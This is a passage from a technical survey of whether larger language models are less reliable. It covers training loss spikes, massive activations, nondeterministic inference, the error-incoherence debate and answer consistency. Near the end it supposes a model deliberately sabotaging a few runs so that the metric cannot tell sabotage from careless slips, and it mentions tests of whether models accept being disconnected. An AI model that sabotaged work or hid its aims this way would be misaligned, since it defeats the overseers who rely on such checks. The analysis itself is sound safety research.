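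Finding rare features also takes more text. Suppose that a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the two-millionth most common feature appears half as often as the one-millionth. If the number of features doubles, seeing the rarest ones as often as before takes about twice as many tokens, and each token takes twice as much computation. The total computation grows about fourfold, or eightfold if the model's width doubles too. This rough estimate suggests that the rarest features of the largest models will be the hardest to find.

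Another problem is that reconstruction error, a common measure of whether an autoencoder has captured enough, can mislead. It is the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, and Xu's November paper shows why a small distance can be misleading. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 percent. The same changes to the scores of two very unlikely words barely affect the prediction, although the scores have moved equally far.

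Xu sorted the directions of the last vector by how strongly the output matrix amplifies them, then replaced each text's component along the weakest 5 percent with an average. In all ten models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, this shifted the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but raised the loss several times as much. The most likely next words often differ mainly along those weak directions. A tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

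An autoencoder could therefore rebuild a vector almost perfectly and still lose the information that decides between two words. Xu didn't test autoencoders, but some researchers check them by putting the rebuilt vector back into the model and measuring the change in its loss. In Xu's compression test, removing the 10 or 20 percent of directions that the output matrix amplifies least raised the loss more than removing directions at random. Removing the directions expected to affect the prediction least raised it less, in all ten models.

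## Whether larger models are less stable inside

Critics of scaling also worry that larger models are less stable internally. This can mean that the loss jumps during training, that a few internal values grow extremely large, or that a finished model's answers change when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. These problems have different causes, and only the jumps in loss are clearly linked to model size.

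### Why a setting that works in a small model fails in a large one

The learning rate, η, sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. Suppose the loss near its minimum is shaped like a valley with curvature c. Each step of simple gradient descent multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηc. If ηc is 0.5, the distance halves. If ηc is 2.5, the factor is −1.5, so the parameters land on the opposite slope, 1.5 times as far from the floor. Training becomes unstable once ηc is above 2, because the distance then grows with every step.

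*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows how this produces a spike in a model with only two parameters, whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The minima form a valley along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across it is w₁² + w₂². At w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1/4 the curvature is about 16, so training is stable at a learning rate of 0.1 but not at 0.15. At the higher rate, the parameters jump back and forth across the valley and the loss rises sharply. They may then settle in a flatter part of the valley, but not if the rate is too high.

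Width affects how far each training step shifts a layer's output, because each output is a sum over m inputs, where m is the width. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, per step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. If those changes line up with the inputs, the output shifts by about η × m × the typical input. With η at 0.001 and inputs of about 1, the output shifts by about 1 at a width of 1,000 and 8 at a width of 8,000. Keeping the shift constant requires a learning rate proportional to 1/m. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters, N, grows as m², so the learning rate should fall as 1/√N.

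*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, found approximately this relationship in small test models. The developers then used it to choose learning rates for the full-size models, such as 0.0003 at 7 billion parameters and 0.00015 at 32 billion. Yang and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers can instead scale each layer's starting values and learning rate with its width. The best base learning rate then stays about the same as the model gets wider, so developers can tune it on a small model and copy it to a large one.

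Training can look very similar at different model sizes when developers scale the settings properly. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Their loss curves were nearly identical after the developers divided each model's loss by its final value.

### Loss spikes in large runs

Well-chosen settings did not prevent every loss spike. The K2-Horizon developers counted a spike whenever the loss rose more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. After a serious spike, they could restart the run from an earlier saved copy. The counts below include spikes in training that they later discarded.

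| Parameters | Training tokens | Spikes | Spikes per trillion tokens | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 67 | 13 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 226 | 10 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 509 | 23 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | 105 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion, mixture-of-experts | 21.9 trillion | 33 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 375 billion, mixture-of-experts | 15.1 trillion | 376 | 25 | 40 |

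The largest model had the most spikes per token, but the 7-billion-parameter model had nearly as many. Size alone can't explain the differences, because the 32-billion-parameter model had only a fifth as many spikes as the 7-billion one, even though both were trained on the same text in the same order.

The 375-billion model also lacked a safeguard against extreme values that the four models from 3.7 to 36 billion had. Transformers regularly rescale each token's vector so that its squared values average 1. In a vector of 8,192 values, a single value can still reach √8,192, or about 90, if the others are near zero, and this limit is higher for longer vectors. The safeguard splits the vector into eight groups and rescales each one separately, which lowers the limit to √1,024, or 32. *K2-Horizon* reports that the safeguard made training much more stable, but the 7-billion model had it and still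 needed 43 rollbacks.

Most spikes were brief. In the first phase of the 375-billion run, half of the spikes in the training that the developers kept lasted four steps or fewer. Others recurred after restarts. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The developers restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, though new spikes soon followed. This suggests that the spikes depended on the state of the model or optimiser as well as on the text. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from small models, where skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next ones.

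The timing of the spikes also suggests that the settings affect them. The 0.9-billion model's learning rate fell gradually, and 91 percent of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. The other runs held the rate constant after a warm-up, and only 43 to 67 percent of their spikes came that early. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model whose learning rate also fell gradually, says that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training.

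Chen and colleagues traced a more damaging kind of spike to rounding. Over a long run, Adam can shift all of a model's token scores by the same amount. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. But developers usually train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024. If scores of 10 and 11 drift to 1,000 and 1,001, both round to 1,000, so the two tokens become equally likely when one should be 2.7 times as likely as the other.

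In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rounding error in the output layer grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose permanently. Lower precision made training fail sooner, while computing that layer in FP32, a 32-bit format, prevented the failure for as long as they trained. Penalising large scores, subtracting the average drift and using a simpler optimiser for the output layer all helped, but only the simpler optimiser kept training stable at the highest learning rate. The models had only 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so this failure doesn't require a large model, although the researchers used unusually high learning rates to provoke it.

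Other comparisons by size are mixed. In *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), a mixture-of-experts model that used 1.6 billion parameters per token spiked much more often than one that used 0.4 billion. Sharing some computation between attention heads, the parallel units that mix information between tokens, reduced the spikes. In *MSign* (2026), all four test models, which had 5 million, 40 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, collapsed during training without the proposed optimiser. The two larger models failed after 2,000 to 3,000 steps and the two smaller ones after 30,000 to 50,000, but the models also differed in design.

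Developers of the largest models still need special measures to keep training stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes significant instability when training trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. When the loss spikes, the training system returns to a slightly earlier point and temporarily uses expert choices computed in advance, so that the router and the rest of the model no longer change at the same time. The developers also limit some intermediate values to between −10 and 10. *Motif 3* (2026) uses QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights behind attention scores when those scores grow too large. In early tests, QK-Clip drove some weights towards zero because it shrank them faster than training could restore them.

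Larger models are harder to train, mainly because settings that suit a small model fail in a wider one. But poor settings and low precision also destabilise small models, and careful tuning can make a larger model more stable than a smaller one. Researchers still don't know which mechanism causes most spikes in the largest runs. Instability mainly wastes computation, and 59 percent of the 375-billion-parameter model's spikes happened in training that its developers discarded.

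### Massive activations

A massive activation is an internal value hundreds or thousands of times larger than those around it. An outlier feature is a coordinate of the model's vectors that takes unusually large values on many tokens. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues reported that outlier features spread to every layer of a transformer when it reaches about 6.7 billion parameters, so they seemed to result from size.

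Outliers make quantization less accurate. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. If these are spread evenly from −1 to 1, they are about 0.008 apart. If one outlier stretches the range to between −60 and 60, the gap grows to about 0.47, and everything between −0.23 and 0.23 rounds to zero. Dettmers and colleagues avoided most of this error by handling the few outlier coordinates separately in 16 bits.

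*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as large as the others. In layer 7, the rescaling step amplifies coordinates where the first token is already strong, and the feed-forward block then makes the result vastly larger. Because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, the large values carry through to later layers. The paper reports the same pattern in models of different sizes and families.

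Attention to the first token becomes much stronger in the layer after the massive activation appears. An attention head has to divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens, and the standard formula never gives any token exactly zero, so a head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. By this point the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the text is, which makes it a convenient place to put unneeded weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) supports this explanation. Changing the formula to allow weights of exactly zero made the outliers much smaller and reduced the accuracy the model lost when compressed.

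*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which deleting individual weights that generate massive activations severely damaged language models. Weakening the activations slightly, rather than removing them, can help. When Shi, Wang and colleagues zeroed some of the most amplified coordinates at the input to attention, Qwen3-4B's average score on five tests rose from 64.4 to 64.9 without retraining. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model needs an attention sink, though not at full strength.

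Delisle and Tan also measured how much of the variation in a middle layer lies along a single direction. Massive activations can make one direction dominant.

| Model | Parameters | Share along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 93.4% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 96.4% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 95.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 78.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 99.9% |
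| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 96.9% |

The share doesn't rise steadily with size, and it varies far more between model families than within them. Models well below 6.7 billion parameters also had a dominant direction, so massive activations aren't limited to large models. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which was about how many layers the outliers reached.

A dominant direction lowers a model's effective rank and can make sparse autoencoders look better than they are. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen2.5 explained 99.96 percent of the total variation. But they missed a third of the variation outside the dominant direction, which made up only about 0.1 percent of the total. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced this error by 34 percent.

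Massive activations are large but stable. *MUON-RT* (2026) found attention scores of about 4,800 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in heads that focus on an attention sink. Further training changed the maximum by no more than 1 percent. The evidence suggests that the standard design of attention, rather than model size, is the main cause of these values. They are a weakness mainly when someone tries to compress, edit or inspect the model.

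### Answers that change with rounding

Setting the temperature to zero turns off random sampling, so the program always picks the highest-scoring token. The same prompt can still produce different answers because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

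Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. Running exactly the same batch twice gives identical results. But users can't control how many other people are using the server, so to them the answer varies unpredictably.

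Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, and many such differences are harmless, but some affect the result. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

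The effect can be larger for models that reason at length before answering. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On the AIME mathematics competition, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. For an ordinary model of the same size, it was under 2 points in BF16. AIME has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a 500-question test, the reasoning model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

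Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the tokens a small Qwen model chose when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Out of 32,640 choices, 320 changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and none in FP32. The typical change in the scores was eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, which exactly matches the difference in step size. Some text lengths produced no change in the scores at all, so a single test can make a system look repeatable when it isn't.

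The same disturbance changes a model's output probabilities less when the model is confident. A small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50 percent moves by about 2.5 percentage points, while a probability of 99 percent moves by about 0.1 points.

There is little sign that larger models are more sensitive to rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in token probabilities for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batching changed the next token while the preceding text was still identical.

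| Model | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.36% | 0.45% | 0.59% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.51% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.67% | 0.86% | 1.27% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 1.16% | 1.02% | 1.09% |

The larger Qwen2.5 model changed less often on all three tests, while the two Llama models had no consistent order. These studies stop at 14 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues also used only one processor at a time, whereas the largest models run on many, so the order of addition can vary in more ways.

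### Restoring exact repeatability

Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes the cause of the variation. When Thinking Machines switched to such software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software was slower, though. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Later systems have reduced this slowdown. Xin and colleagues kept most of the fast methods but stopped the software from choosing between them according to the batch. On models with 30 and 70 billion parameters, this took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the batches, and processed 15 to 324 percent more text in a given time than software that makes every operation independent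 of the batch. Chu and colleagues recheck only near-ties, which were 15 to 19 percent of tokens for two ordinary models but about half for a reasoning model.

Some built-in deterministic modes do not always give repeatable results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them with different batches, with prompts split into pieces, and with stored results from earlier requests. One mode gave identical scores in every test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but often failed to do so on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers also built their own system and used formal verification software to prove that it was repeatable. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the serving programs' normal modes.

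Changing the model is less effective than changing the software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a small model to widen the gap between its top two candidates. The share of answers that changed with batching fell from 54 to 38 percent, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Exact repeatability can also make training more stable. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another updates the model, and rounding differences can lead the two programs to calculate different probabilities for the same token. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, training collapsed with the standard software but stayed stable when both programs produced identical numbers. Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse and prevented it either by making the numbers identical or by correcting statistically for the mismatch. In both cases the software around the model caused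 the problem, and engineers could fix it without making the model smaller.

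## Whether larger models give the same answer twice

Software that makes a model's arithmetic repeatable removes only a small part of the variation that users see, because most programs still draw tokens at random and two people rarely word a question the same way. In January, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reported that on the hardest questions, random variation tends to account for a larger share of errors as models grow. In October, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) measured the same data in other ways and found that the larger models changed their answers less. Both can be right, because the share of errors that come from variation can rise while the variation falls.

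### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12, while another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both are off by 2 every time, so both have an average squared error of 4. But the first model makes the same mistake every time, while the second model's answers scatter around the right one. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error:

error = bias² + variance

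The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their average. The first model's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, with each summed over all the questions in a test. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and asked it the same questions repeatedly.

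The question was how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make errors that are mostly bias, while failures in a system whose errors were mostly variance would look more like industrial accidents.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The main tests used three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software for SWE-bench. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used 10 different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each set, so some of the variance comes from differences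 between prompts.

On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when a model reasoned longer or took more actions. To show this, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Models reason longer about harder questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

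Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this problem by dividing the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Getting stuck could still explain both the length and the inconsistency, since a stuck model may reason for longer and then guess. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, which is closer to a controlled experiment, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes the inconsistency.

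The results for model size were more mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easy groups but rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on its hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

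Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each transformer read its position as a string of digits and predicted the next step. Larger transformers followed the correct path for longer. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so error-incoherence rose. But the transformers always chose the most probable digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path. The variance must have come from differences between the 4,096 starting points, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model repeats its answers.

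Averaging several answers reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If variance made up half of a model's error, averaging 32 answers would lower that share, the error-incoherence, to about 0.03. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

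### Why a more accurate model can score as less coherent

In the tests of model size, each answer was a single letter. Hägele and colleagues gave the chosen letter a probability of about 1 and every other letter a probability of about 10⁻¹² instead of zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. They then averaged the logarithms of these probabilities to find a model's average answer. This makes the "average" answer practically the same as the most common one. For example, if a model answers A eight times and B once, the average logarithm is about −3.1 for A and −24.6 for B, so A gets about two billion times as much weight.

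Graham and colleagues show that error-incoherence then comes down to a simple count:

error-incoherence ≈ answers that differ from the model's most common answer / wrong answers

If the most common answer to a question is right, the two counts are equal, and the score is about 1 no matter how rarely the model gives a wrong answer. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on four made-up sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

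| Invented model | Times right | Times it chose each wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 8 | 1 and 0 | 1.000 |
| Usually wrong in the same way | 1 | 8 and 0 | 0.125 |
| Slightly better than guessing | 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.997 |
| Guessing evenly | 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.940 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each departs from its usual answer once in nine tries. They differ only in that the second model's usual answer is wrong, so its one answer that counts as variance is the correct one. A model that guesses evenly among the three options scores lower than one that is right eight times in nine.

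The same thing can happen over a whole test. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions 10 times, and any model that gets a question wrong all 10 times gives the same wrong answer each time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 20, each 8 times in 10 | 10, each 9 times in 10 |
| Questions it always gets right | 40 | 85 |
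| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 440 | 60 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 40 | 10 |
| Error-incoherence | 40/440 = 0.09 | 10/60 = 0.17 |

The stronger model changes its answer a quarter as often, yet its error-incoherence is nearly twice as high because steady mistakes fell proportionally more (from 400 to 50) than slips did (from 40 to 10). The ratio accurately describes the errors that remain but doesn't measure how many there are.

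Hägele and colleagues report similar results with the Brier score, which uses squared differences and ordinary averages, but the difficulty remains. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, its Brier error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then p, so it rises with the model's accuracy on the question. In the example above, it would go from 0.07 to 0.15.

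Invented examples show only that the ratio could mislead, so Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures to the answers from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models:

- the entropy of the answers to each question
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

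On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The other four measures were lower for the largest model in all three families. The same was true on both the full GPQA test and its hardest fifth.

These measures also depend on accuracy, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. The fourth measure partly avoids this by counting only questions that the model usually gets right. Its fall suggests that larger models do err less often, even on these questions.

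### How much the two sides disagree

Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Graham and colleagues. But Hägele's co-author Sohl-Dickstein had already answered an earlier critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by a forum user called RobertM. RobertM pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent while making almost no errors. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure describes what a model's remaining errors are like, separately from how many it makes. Sohl-Dickstein added that, even in RobertM's example, it would be reassuring to know that any bad behaviour was unlikely to be the same from one run to the next.

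The argument led to a change of wording. In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence", while the current paper and Anthropic's blog post about it use "error incoherence".

Sohl-Dickstein's reply also applies to the model that is right eight times in nine, since all of its errors are departures from its usual answer. The reply is less helpful for the claim about size, because the paper's abstract still says that larger models are "more incoherent" in several settings. Readers could easily take this to mean that larger models change their answers more, but Graham and colleagues found that they change them less.

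Sohl-Dickstein sees a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of three settings. One is the experiment with small transformers. The other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither tests whether a larger language model gives the same answer twice. In the third setting, the Qwen3 comparison, the trend depended on how hard the questions were.

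The finding about reasoning length is better supported. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. If accuracy were driving the ratio, that should usually have lowered it, but the ratio rose. The variance rose too, so longer reasoning went with more variable answers as well as a larger share of variable errors.

### When a different answer is not a failure

A model may also change its answer because the question has several reasonable readings or because the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues mention an experiment in which models had to choose which nation's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so some of the earlier variation may have come from indifference. The same could be true of Sonnet 4, which switched between two options in almost every answer to a question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues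 chose that example because it was one of the most variable in their data.

To rule out these explanations as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, unambiguous questions with either high stakes or an obvious good answer. One question is whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. They collected 20 answers to each question from every model, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time.

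The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, all 20 answers to a question took the same position for 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The average entropy was 0.06 nats, about what a model would score if, on three questions in ten, one of its 20 answers contradicted the rest. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves much more. These models all started from the same GPT-4.1 model, so the difference came from their training.

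This test catches only glaring contradictions, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the questions they consider clear-cut may be the ones companies already train their models to answer consistently. The test is good evidence that current models don't constantly change their answers to important, simple questions. It can't isolate the effect of size, because the 16 models also differ in age and training.

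### Rewording the question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, turned off random sampling and varied the wording of the questions instead. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four tests, then used two automatic checks to remove rewordings that had changed the meaning. They graded mathematics answers as right or wrong, and factual answers as right, wrong or "not attempted". For each question, they compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all the wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differed.

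They tested six sizes of Qwen3:

| Parameters | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
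| 32 billion | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

Mismatch mostly falls as models get larger, with a large drop in mathematics. The smallest model looks steady on SimpleQA only because it got none of the original questions right, so its result could change only between a wrong answer and no attempt. A model that gave a different wrong answer to every wording would look perfectly steady by this measure.

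Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, mismatch rises slightly on three of the four tests, by about 10 questions on TruthfulQA, eight on GSM8K and one on MATH-500. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter check of the rewordings, the gap nearly disappeared with one extra checking model and reversed with another. The rise is therefore more likely noise than a sign that consistency gets worse above 14 billion parameters, though the gains may well be levelling off.

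Many of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model got 94 percent of the original GSM8K problems right, yet on 16 percent of the problems it answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. The true figure may be lower than 16 percent, because human checkers thought that about 8 percent of the rewordings changed the problem. With about eight rewordings per problem, up to half of the problems could include a faulty one.

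In December 2025, Dong, Zhang and colleagues set a harder test in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They took 541 instructions, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, and made nine close variants of each. Some variants changed only the wording, while others added a compatible requirement or altered a detail, such as the number of words. A program checked the responses, and a model passed only if it followed the original and all nine variants.

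GPT-5 followed 95.9 percent of the original instructions but passed only 78.4 percent of the sets of ten, a relative drop of 18.3 percent. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 58.0 and 22.2 percent, a relative drop of 61.8 percent. Larger models generally did better, but Qwen3-14B passed more sets than Qwen3-32B despite following fewer of the original instructions. Training also mattered. Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1 both have 70 billion parameters, but Llama 3.3 passed 71.0 percent of the sets and Llama 3.1 only 57.1 percent.

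The size of the drop depends partly on accuracy. If a model's successes on the variants were independent, each with a probability equal to its accuracy on the originals, GPT-5 would pass 66 percent of the sets and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.4 percent. Both did better, because a model that can follow one version of an instruction can usually follow its close variants. The small model's larger relative drop therefore doesn't prove that it is less consistent for its level of ability, but someone who needs every version to work should still expect far more failures from it.

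In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) told models to answer as one of 41 personas, such as a biologist or a lawyer, and varied the prompt format and the randomness of sampling. Of the questions a model answered correctly in at least one of 48 settings, they measured the share it got wrong in at least one other. That share fell from 99 percent for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to 58 percent at 7 billion and 53 percent at 14 billion. The average difference in accuracy between settings fell from 6.6 percentage points to 1.0, then rose to 1.6. Zhou and colleagues (2024) also found that larger models were steadier across prompts, though their answers to some questions remained unstable.

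### Which measure suits which risk

For someone who asks a question once, the useful numbers are the error rate and the rate at which answers change. In the two-model example, the stronger model gives 60 wrong answers out of 1,000 and the weaker one gives 440. The stronger model is much safer to rely on, whatever its error-incoherence.

The ratio is more useful for deciding whether to ask several times and take the most common answer. Doing so would remove the stronger model's 10 slips, which are a sixth of its errors, and the weaker model's 40, which are an eleventh of its errors. The remaining errors would need a different remedy, such as better training, more information or an outside check.

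Steady mistakes are especially dangerous when a company runs thousands of copies of a model, because every copy can fail in the same way at once. But the company would need to know how many steady mistakes there are, which the ratio doesn't measure. The stronger model has the higher ratio but an eighth as many steady mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues designed the ratio for the risk that a capable AI pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. RobertM objects that they assume AI systems won't deceive people about their aims. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would show up as bias. That holds only if the system misbehaves in most runs of the same test. A model that deliberately sabotaged three runs in 30 and did the other 27 correctly would have an error-incoherence close to 1, as would a model that made three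 careless mistakes. Researchers would have to examine the three bad runs to tell the two models apart.

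## Whether errors build up faster in the long answers of larger models

A biography with 30 facts in it is fully right only if all 30 are right, so a small error rate matters more as an answer gets longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. The length it can manage with a success rate of s is therefore

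length = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error | Steps with an 80% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

In a 2023 debate, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of arithmetic to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed, because the chance of an answer with no errors shrinks exponentially with length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to show that raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task a model can finish, even though the gain looks trivial on a short test.

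These gains still take a lot of computation. Under the one-sixth law described earlier, halving the removable loss takes 64 times the computation. If a model's chance of an error fell in proportion to that loss, which nobody has shown, each doubling of answer length would also take 64 times the computation.

Real errors aren't independent, however. A model may correct a mistake later in its answer, in which case the formula underestimates its accuracy. An uncorrected mistake may also make further mistakes more likely, because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own errors.

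### Later claims in a long answer

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that this second effect gets stronger with model size, and concludes that larger language models are less reliable. The study covers 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies for the FActScore test, answered open-ended questions from LongFact++, and described things from WildHallucinations that real users had asked chatbots about. A Claude model split each answer into claims and searched the web or a saved set of web pages for evidence for each one. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to show how the share of unsupported claims changed between the start and the end of an answer.

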